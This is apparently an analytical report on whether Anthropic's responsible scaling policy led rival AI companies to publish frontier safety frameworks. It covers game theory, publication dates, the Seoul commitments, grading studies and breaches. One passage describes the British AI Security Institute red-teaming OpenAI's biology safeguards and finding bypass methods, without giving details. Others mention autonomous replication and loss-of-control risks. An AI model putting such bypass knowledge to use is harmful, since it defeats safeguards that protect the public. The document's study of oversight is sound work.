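Now suppose that a new law gives companies that finish their safeguards first some protection from lawsuits, raising the value of legal safety from 20 to 30. The net results become +5 and −60, so each company prefers to hold back if the other does and to carry on if the other carries on. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The next table shows how one company fares in each outcome, compared with both carrying on.

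| What happens | Legal safety worth 20 | Legal safety worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 50 |
| The company carries on and its rival holds back | 45 | 45 |
| Both carry on | 0 | 0 |
| The company holds back and its rival carries on | −70 | −60 |

If one company stops first and its rival can see that it has, a difference of 10 in the rival's payoff for matching determines whether the restraint spreads. The rival gets 45 by carrying on in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would get 40 by matching, so it carries on and the leader loses 70. In the assurance game, it would get 50 by matching, so it matches and both gain 50.

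A company's choice depends heavily on whether it can see what its rival has done. If each has to choose without knowing, it stands to gain 5 by holding back alongside its rival and to lose 60 by holding back alone, so it would need to be more than 60/65, or about 92%, confident that its rival would hold back. If legal safety were worth 60, the gain would be 35 and the loss 30, and the threshold would fall to about 46%. Even in an assurance game, then, a company may race simply because it doesn't trust its rival.

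### Whether conditional promises can hold

The best reply to the view that only undemanding promises spread is that companies may be in an assurance game. In such a game, a company that says "we will stop if you stop" has a reason to keep its word once the other stops, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have a reason to break it. Companies in an assurance game could accept real delay without a treaty or a regulator, provided that each could check on the others.

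Conditional promises can hold in a prisoner's dilemma too, if the companies expect to face the same choice many times and can punish a breach by racing next time. That threat stops deterring a breach if one of them believes that a single lead could decide the contest permanently.

Anthropic has made a promise of this conditional kind about models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will do at least as much as those competitors and will delay its own models until it can. This condition weakens the promise. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether the condition is met, and a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to leave it unmet.

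Companies in an assurance game can also get stuck if each promises to do more once the others have. All of them may then wait, even though all would prefer to hold back together. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to loosen them, but now starts from a lower level and will go further if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This change makes it more important that another company goes first.

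If Karnofsky is right that too many companies have no wish to slow down, neither game describes the industry. Those companies would value a joint pause at less than zero, rather than the 40 assumed in the example. No conditional promise could persuade them to join, and a law would have to change their payoffs by much more than 10.

Telling a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game requires cases in which rivals had good evidence that a company's pause was real, perhaps from inspectors, and had a model of their own that they could have held back. Without such evidence, rivals might carry on even in an assurance game because they suspected that the pause was a sham. If they carried on despite the evidence, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely. If companies match restraint only when they can verify it, they are probably in an assurance game.

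Companies' attitudes to inspection are also evidence of which game they are in. In an assurance game, a company should be willing to pay for inspectors and let them report to competitors, because proof that it has stopped gives its rival a reason to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would want its rivals to be inspected while it remained free to continue.

The wording of a conditional promise is also a clue to whether a company wants others to join it. A company that does has reason to name the rivals it means, set a date and choose a test that they could pass, while one that would rather carry on can promise to stop under conditions that nobody is likely to meet.

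## Whether Anthropic's policy caused others to adopt theirs

Anthropic published its RSP before any other company had a frontier safety framework, and eleven companies have published one since. This order is what one would expect if Anthropic's example had influenced its rivals, but METR and several governments were also encouraging companies to write such policies during the same period. Seven of the eleven published within fifteen days of each other, around a deadline that most of them had accepted almost nine months earlier.

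### The order of publication

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every public version of the twelve frameworks, using the companies' own pages and archived copies. The table lists each company's first version alongside the outside events that might have prompted it.

| Date | First framework | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | The White House announces safety promises by leading AI companies |
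| September 2023 | | The British government asks companies to describe their safety policies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | |
| 26 September 2023 | | METR, then ARC Evals, publishes a general model for scaling policies |
| 27 October 2023 | | Companies publish their replies to the British government |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | |
| 21 May 2024 | | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
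| 17 June 2024 | Naver | |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 | |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI (draft) | The Paris summit opens, and the Seoul deadline falls due |
| 11 February 2025 | Cohere | |
| 17 February 2025 | NVIDIA | |
| 2 August 2025 | | European duties on makers of general-purpose AI models begin |
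| 29 September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | | Most of SB 53 takes effect |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is an AI company from Abu Dhabi, Cohere is a Canadian AI developer, and Magic is a start-up that builds AI for programming.

Five companies published their first frameworks between September 2023 and July 2024. No company published a first framework in the next seven months. Then seven did in February 2025, and Zhu's count was still twelve in September 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. By Zhu's dates, only seven of those frameworks were new and all seven had appeared by 17 February, so the 2025 figure doesn't show the practice spreading through the year.

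These seven companies were working to the same date. They are very unlikely to have been reacting to one another, because a large company needs more than a few days to write and approve such a policy.

### What rivals had heard by the end of 2023

Anthropic had its own reasons for adopting a policy first. In March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, it said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. But by the time its rivals wrote their own frameworks, they had heard the idea from several sources.

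METR was one of them. A week after Anthropic published its RSP, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a version that any developer could adopt. It had five parts:

- **Limits:** which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch early signs of those abilities.
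- **Response:** whether it will pause if the abilities arrive before the safeguards do.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR said it had been consulting several parties. It pointed readers to discussions of the idea by Anthropic, a Californian state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. It also thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. METR may have known from advising companies that others were drafting policies, or it may only have been hopeful.

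In the autumn of 2023, a rival could therefore copy either Anthropic's policy or the ideal version that people at ARC Evals had in mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained in a comment quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that people were confusing this ideal with Anthropic's, the one real policy. METR has continued to promote such policies. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it lists the published frameworks, links to example drafts and offers to help any company that wants to write its own.

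The White House commitments of July 2023 were less demanding. Companies promised to test their models and protect the weights, and some promised to check whether a model could copy itself, but they did not have to name a test result at which they would stop.

The British government came closer to asking for a framework. In September 2023 Donelan asked leading companies to describe their policies before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling". UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that under such a policy, a company would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow down or pause. Those are if-then commitments, and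 the government asked Anthropic's rivals about them in the same month that Anthropic published its own.

Anthropic replied in a letter of 5 October (Anthropic, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, 2023). Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had also published replies by 27 October, and the government's list includes one from Inflection AI, a smaller American developer. The replies described each company's practices area by area, but only Anthropic had a finished framework to cite.

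The other six companies' responses are some of the best evidence on how much an example can do alone. OpenAI published a framework 52 days after the replies appeared, and Google DeepMind took nearly seven months. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took more than fifteen months, and Inflection has never published one. Those last four companies knew what Anthropic had done and that a government was interested, but this was not enough to get a framework from any of them before 2025.

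Some of the government's interest also began with the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), recounts that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023. They discussed the risk of human extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Two of Anthropic's main rivals were asking the government to pay attention to the dangers four months before the RSP existed, so they may have been moving towards policies of their own.

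### What the Seoul commitments require

The Seoul commitments turned a general request into a promise with a date. The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* also commits them to the following:

- They will assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
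- They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. Outsiders they trust, including their home governments where appropriate, should have a say.
- They will explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one.
- They will assign people and money to the work, and report publicly on it unless doing so would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

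The strictest promise is not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot bring its risks below the company's threshold. This promise has no exception for cases where rivals continue to develop or deploy such models.

However, nobody has the power to inspect or punish the companies, and the companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company with less advanced models could argue that it had nothing to report.

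The wording of the commitments comes mainly from two sources. The list of good practices, which includes protecting unreleased weights and helping users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, repeats the White House commitments of 2023 almost word for word. Ritchie and colleagues write that the part about frameworks drew on those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Anthropic's example may therefore have reached other companies through officials.

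Companies could also see that governments might later impose binding rules. In February 2024 the British government said it expected every country eventually to want such rules for the most capable models. Freshfields reported that 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit to work together on identifying dangerous levels of capability. Signing a voluntary text was an easy way for a company to influence any later rules.

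### Who kept the promise to publish

By the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework, if xAI's draft counts. Four more companies have joined the commitments since the Seoul summit. Of these, Magic and NVIDIA have frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax, both Chinese, do not.

Twelve of the twenty companies therefore have a framework. Of the eight without one, the remaining six are Inflection, the French developer Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, China's Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung. IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

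Every company on METR's list of publishers is a signatory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers whether or not they signed, which allows a comparison with companies that never did. Two of the nine, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, are not signatories, and neither had published a framework by summer 2026.

| Group | Companies | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
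| Original signatories that already had one | 3 | 3 |
| Other original signatories | 13 | 7 |
| Later signatories | 4 | 2 |
| Non-signatories in the 2026 index | 2 | 0 |

The second row is the fairest measure of what the promise achieved. Of the thirteen companies that signed without a framework, seven (54%) later published one. Some of those seven might have done so anyway, because a company that already plans to write a policy has less to lose by promising one. Studies of Responsible Care faced the same difficulty. Two non-signatories are far too few for a reliable comparison, and both are Chinese companies under different pressures from most of the signatories.

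Not every company signed the commitments before publishing a safety policy. Magic published its policy in July 2024, but a copy of the official list of signatories from that September still had only the original sixteen names, which did not include Magic. The British government added more names on 7 February 2025.

Companies that have not published a framework are equally important evidence. If frameworks spread mainly by example, these companies should have become more likely to publish after February 2025, when they had twelve frameworks to copy and METR's drafts to start from. In both March and December 2025, METR listed the same twelve companies with published frameworks and the same eight signatories without one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish one.

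Part of the explanation may be that by then the practice had reached nearly every company able to build a leading model, leaving few others to persuade. IBM and Samsung, for example, are not competing to build the most powerful models. But Cohere and G42 published without being leaders either, and Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which are among the nine developers graded in the index, had the same examples to follow as everyone else.

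Some published frameworks also omit part of the Seoul promise. In December 2025, METR counted only six that gave conditions for halting both a model's release and its development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

### What the wording reveals about its origins

A detail shared by two policies can sometimes show that one company borrowed from another, which the policies' dates alone cannot show. The rules on when to test a model are useful for this comparison because they contain arbitrary numbers, which two companies are unlikely to choose independently.

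Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 used a twofold rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 used a sixfold rise and three months of fine-tuning progress. A month later Naver said it aimed to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, according to the text Zhu reproduces.

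Google DeepMind's policy refers to a sixfold rise in effective compute, and Naver's to a sixfold rise in performance. Six is an arbitrary number, so Naver very probably took it from Google DeepMind, though it seems to have changed what the number measures. Google DeepMind's rule has the same two parts as Anthropic's, which suggests that it was based on Anthropic's, although METR was advising on such policies and could have given both companies the same design.

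Magic's framework seems to draw more directly on METR's work. One of the four dangers it covers is "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR, then called ARC Evals, used that phrase for its own research, and the September 2023 proposal included this danger as one of two worked examples. The other was biological weapons, which Magic's framework also covers.

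Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" differs by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, the same four grades that OpenAI used in its first framework. If these companies were copying, they copied from whichever framework suited them. Neither adopted Anthropic's term "AI Safety Levels".

Several of the frameworks from February 2025 differ a lot from Anthropic's. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and has no capability thresholds. xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores. One version of its policy allowed release only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. NVIDIA listed large-scale unlawful discrimination among its main risks. These documents share with the earlier ones roughly what the Seoul text asked for, an account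 of the risks, the safeguards and who is responsible.

The frameworks also vary in quality, which is evidence against close copying. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found that a company combining its peers' best practices would score 54%, triple the median. Companies could see their peers' better practices but mostly did not adopt them.

### When publishing became a duty

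Until the summer of 2025, companies published frameworks voluntarily, even when a government had asked them to. The European Union was the first to change this, when its AI Act placed duties on makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Signing the accompanying Code of Practice is one way for a company to show that it meets those duties. The Code requires a company whose models could pose large-scale risks to maintain a safety framework, review it at least every twelve months, and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

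California followed with *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), most of these duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026.

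New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to have and publish safety policies. All twelve companies had published theirs by then, so the act cannot explain why any of them started.

The Californian law was partly a response to what companies had already done. According to its findings, the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a collection of legal rules and cases). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the law as a "very light-touch" successor to SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

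The date after which a new framework stops being evidence of voluntary imitation depends on the developer. For a large developer covered by the Californian law, 29 September 2025 is a sensible cut-off, because from that day it knew it would have to publish within about three months. For one that sells its most capable models in Europe, the cut-off is 2 August 2025. A smaller company, or one outside both markets, could still publish voluntarily today, and its decision would be useful evidence.

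So far the cut-off has not changed the count, because the last new framework appeared in February 2025. The laws have not led a thirteenth company to publish a framework, probably because most developers large enough to be covered by SB 53 had already published one.

Laws have changed what the twelve companies with existing policies publish. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In it, Anthropic promises to publish any changes, and the reasons for them, within thirty days, in language that Zhu found almost identical to the law's. xAI published a new version of its policy on 30 December, and OpenAI added a governance framework in May 2026.

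Microsoft's revision shows that a law can also lead a company to reduce a commitment to the legal minimum. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the European Code, citing regulatory obligations. Companies that revise their frameworks now may therefore become more alike by following the same rules, without influencing one another.

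### Which explanation fits which company

OpenAI is the company Anthropic is most likely to have influenced directly. It published its policy ninety days after Anthropic did, it used a similar trigger for testing, and no government had yet given it a deadline. But it had also just answered the British government's question about when it would pause, and METR had published a model for such policies that it could use. Anthropic's example may have led OpenAI to publish sooner or shaped what it wrote. The evidence does not rule out that OpenAI would have published much the same policy a few months later without it.

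The Seoul summit explains the timing of Google DeepMind's framework better than Anthropic's policy does. Google DeepMind published the framework eight months after Anthropic's policy and four days before the British government announced the Seoul commitments. A company that wanted only to match Anthropic had no reason to wait for that week. The framework's contents still seem to draw on earlier work by Anthropic or METR, so officials may have determined only when it was published.

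Naver promised a framework at the Seoul summit and delivered it 27 days later, well ahead of the deadline. It borrowed a detail from Google DeepMind. The government's request is the most likely reason Naver wrote a policy at all, and Google DeepMind's example helped it write one quickly.

As far as the official list shows, Magic is the only company that published a policy after the Seoul summit without first signing the summit's commitments. Its policy shows the idea spreading without a promise to a government, but the policy's language suggests the idea came from METR.

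The government deadline best explains the seven frameworks published in February 2025. Anthropic's policy had been public for more than sixteen months when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, all in the week before the Paris summit. Cohere, G42 and xAI, which had also signed at Seoul, published in the same few days. NVIDIA, which joined the commitments later, missed the deadline by a week.

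Legal requirements don't directly explain any of the first adoptions, but companies may have expected regulation, since California's legislators were debating SB 1047 during 2024 and the European AI Act had already passed. That expectation would have given every large developer a reason to have a policy ready, whatever Anthropic did.

None of the eleven later adoptions passes the test of cost, either, because publishing a framework is written adoption and not costly restraint.

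The remaining argument that Anthropic's policy influenced other companies is that it gave governments a model they could ask those companies to follow. British officials told companies in October 2023 that several of them were already practising capability scaling, and California's legislators later cited the frameworks as established practice. On this account, p, the chance that a rival adopts a framework after the leader does, was high, but only because governments asked rivals to adopt one.

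How much of that credit belongs to Anthropic depends on what would have happened without it. METR would still have had the idea, and Donelan was discussing responsible scaling within a week of the RSP's publication, if not before. But METR would have lacked a company willing to try it. OpenAI might have become that company by early 2024, in time for officials to cite its framework at Seoul. In that case, Anthropic's example brought the first frameworks forward by some months but made little difference to how many companies had one by February 2025. If OpenAI was waiting for another company to go first, Anthropic's contribution was much larger. OpenAI's drafts and internal messages from the autumn of 2023 could help settle this, but they are not public.

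## How much the published frameworks restrain the companies

A published framework restrains a company only if it contains definite promises and the company keeps them. Researchers have graded the promises in detail, but it is harder to check whether companies keep them because most of the relevant work is not public.

### How definite the promises are

The most thorough grading of the texts is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to all twelve frameworks. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

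- **Risk identification:** how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it was near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

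Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A company got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 50% on one it covered moderately well but with important gaps. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 was third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately high, based on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop, so the low totals matter less than where the companies lost marks.

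The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Risk analysis was the weakest of the four groups, with a median of 17%. A company that copied the best provision on every point would score 39% on risk analysis and 75% on governance. SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow good governance practices from other industries but mostly haven't, whereas nobody may yet know how to measure some of the risks. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

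Much of the wording is vague. Many companies set a threshold at "meaningful uplift", for example, without explaining how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. None set a measurable standard for their safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks that their filters must stop. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No framework scored above 50% on whether the company would clearly halt development when its safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25% or less. SaferAI concludes that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

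A framework that permits almost any decision does little to restrain a company. It could still be useful internally, as Karnofsky says Anthropic's framework was when the company's security team asked for more staff. SaferAI accepts that flexible wording may suit companies still learning to manage AI risks, but such wording gives rivals little reason to believe that a company will hold back.

A company can also make ambitious commitments without giving up much. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers. One possible reason is that a company with less capable models doesn't expect to have to act on its promises soon, so it gives up less by making strong ones.

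A newer grading had similar results. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to judge companies on evidence available by 3 June. It based its categories for frameworks on SaferAI's, but let the experts decide how much weight to give each category. Anthropic's framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, received an F.

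The institute found that the companies had published fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth". For instance, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety, and xAI names nobody who must act when a model crosses a threshold. The experts also criticised four companies for weakening their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

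### What companies can show they have done

The White House commitments of 2023 are older than most of the frameworks, and researchers have studied in detail whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines all sixteen companies that had signed by the end of 2024 and divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, it splits the commitment to research on risks to society into four questions, one of which is whether the company takes steps to protect children.

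A company received a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described. Wang and colleagues used documents available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them, working separately, scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple, which had signed only that July, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%.

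The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies received no points. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, but that score is inflated. Half of the companies received full marks because they made no models that produce audio or images, so the promise didn't apply to them.

A zero on this scale may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but did not disclose it. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not evidence that they had kept their other commitments. Withholding security details may even be sensible, since they could help a thief. The 17% is also out of date. Amazon's framework, published less than six weeks after the cut-off, has nearly three pages on security, and SaferAI scored it highest of the twelve in that area.

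A point in Wang and colleagues' study isn't proof of good conduct either. They credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also doesn't compare the signatories with similar companies that promised nothing. Such a comparison cast doubt on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

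The table shows the eight companies that appear in both studies, with the 2026 grades where they exist.

| Company | Framework text (SaferAI) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Framework grade in 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | C− |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
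| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

The rankings are similar, so companies that promise more may also do more. But all three gradings rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves, so the rankings may be similar because some companies write more than others. An outside audit could distinguish between these explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standard audit exists and that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited.

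### Safeguards against biological weapons

A safeguard in a working product is better evidence of restraint than a document, because it takes resources to run and outsiders can try to break it. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections of May 2025 are the best example. OpenAI introduced similar protections two months later.

OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it was adding safeguards as its models became more capable in biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology and passes anything it finds to a slower model, which judges whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI bans people who try to misuse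 the product and may report extreme cases to the police.

OpenAI gave almost the same reason as Anthropic. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold in its framework, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible."

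The safeguards made the product less useful to some users. In a test on difficult examples, the slower model caught 84% of the content that OpenAI wanted to block, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted blocking some safe uses to catch more of the dangerous ones. Biologists who tested the product before release reported 25 cases in which it was too restrictive.

Both companies found ways to limit the loss of customers. OpenAI planned to give approved researchers a less restricted version, and Anthropic lets some users have models without the filters. These exceptions make the safeguard easier for competitors to copy, because they can do so without losing all their customers in biology.

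OpenAI also put serious effort into testing. The British government's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards over four rounds and found seven methods that worked broadly. OpenAI then blocked all seven. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours on the product and found three partial weaknesses. It judged the product harder to misuse for biology than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

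It is less clear that OpenAI was following Anthropic. OpenAI acted later, used a similar method and gave something up, so the case does well on three of the four tests for influence. But both companies' models were gaining biological knowledge at the same time, and each company's framework required stronger safeguards at about that level of ability. OpenAI had been working with biosecurity experts because it expected to reach its threshold. The British testers' early rounds used an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards, so OpenAI did not design the system from scratch for ChatGPT Agent, and two months would have been very little time to do so.

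Anthropic's launch may still have made it awkward for OpenAI to release a comparable product with weaker protections. Anthropic's RSP may also have encouraged OpenAI, much earlier, to write the framework it was now applying.

It is hard to establish how many other companies have followed. Anthropic said that some had added similar filters but gave no names or dates, and rivals' frameworks are vague. Google DeepMind lists protections that it "may include" once a model crosses the relevant threshold. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere mention measures such as refusing harmful requests or monitoring answers, but SaferAI found that they don't specify which measures apply at which level of ability. A company may use stronger filters than it promises in its framework, so a weak framework doesn't show that the filters are missing.

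### When companies break their promises

The public record contains few clear breaches of published frameworks, because vague promises are difficult to break. In the best-documented case, xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI cites this as a failure to follow through and records no reply from the company.

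xAI could have answered that its framework was still a draft. That would not make the case much more reassuring. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them. In August, xAI published a final version without those thresholds.

Google also released Gemini 2.5, a leading model, in 2025 without publishing safety information at the time. It is less clear that this broke a promise in its framework. In the version SaferAI graded, Google DeepMind says it will aim to inform governments about certain dangerous models, but does not commit to publishing test results. That version came out later in the year, but SaferAI's list of changes from the previous version doesn't include the removal of such a commitment.

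Counting breaches would therefore make xAI look worse than Google partly because xAI had promised more. Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, so OpenAI's rivals may do the same or worse.

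California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. For the companies the law mainly covers, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The bad publicity from a fine may have some effect. But SaferAI points out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and a company worried about fines could protect itself by promising less.

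### Which practices spread, and at what cost

The next table orders some practices roughly by how common they are. The figures for the White House commitments cover practices that companies had published evidence of by the end of 2024.

| Practice | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 of 16 | Wang and colleagues |
| Listing uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 of 16 | Wang and colleagues |
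| Explaining fairly clearly how they decide on development and release | 10 of 12 | SaferAI |
| Publishing any evidence of how they protect model weights | 5 of 16 | Wang and colleagues |
| Firmly committing to outside reviews of whether they follow their framework | 2 of 12 | SaferAI |
| Sharing non-public safety information with a government | 2 of 16 | Wang and colleagues |
| Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | 0 of 12 | SaferAI |
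| Running a controlled trial of how much their current leading model helps people do harm | 0 of 9 | Future of Life Institute |

The most common practices require little of companies and sometimes bring in business. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know. A company may also list unsuitable uses to protect itself from complaints. Companies would have reason to do both even without a leader's example.

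Screening for biological weapons has a moderate cost but need not delay a model, and only some companies adopted it. Outside reviews and government testing have a different drawback for a company, which must give other people information that might embarrass it. Only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, and Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared safety information with a government, through agreements that let the American AI Safety Institute test their models.

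The two practices at the bottom of the table would require a company to give up control or time. If outside evaluators could publish whatever they found, a company might have to defend an unfavourable report in the week of a launch. A controlled trial needs volunteers and careful grading, and it may not finish before the company wants to release the model. Such trials are still possible, and OpenAI ran a small one on ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Participants had an hour to answer written questions about making two biological agents, with and without the product. Using the product didn't have a large effect on their scores, though the trial was too small to detect a modest one.

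This pattern fits the view that rivals adopt the safeguards that burden them least, but it does not directly measure influence. Some practices may be rare because companies doubt that they work, or because companies follow them privately. OpenAI's biological safeguards are the strongest case of a rival accepting a burden soon after Anthropic did. Like Anthropic, however, OpenAI had its protections ready at launch, so it never had to hold back a finished product to keep its promise.

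## What happened when the commitments became costly

Anthropic had its safeguards against biological weapons ready in time. It had also promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and keeping that promise could have cost it far more. Anthropic loosened the promise in stages as its models improved, and dropped the most demanding part in February 2026 without ever having had to act on it.

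### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. It defined scaling as any broad increase in ability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so the commitment also covered gains from better algorithms running on fewer chips.

Anthropic also planned a safety margin. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute rose fourfold, and it aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model at the threshold would need a further sixfold rise to become dangerous. A model that crossed the threshold just after one test would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous.

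What happened after an alarm depended on how ready the company was:

- If the security measures for the next safety level were in place, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
- If they were not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
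- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

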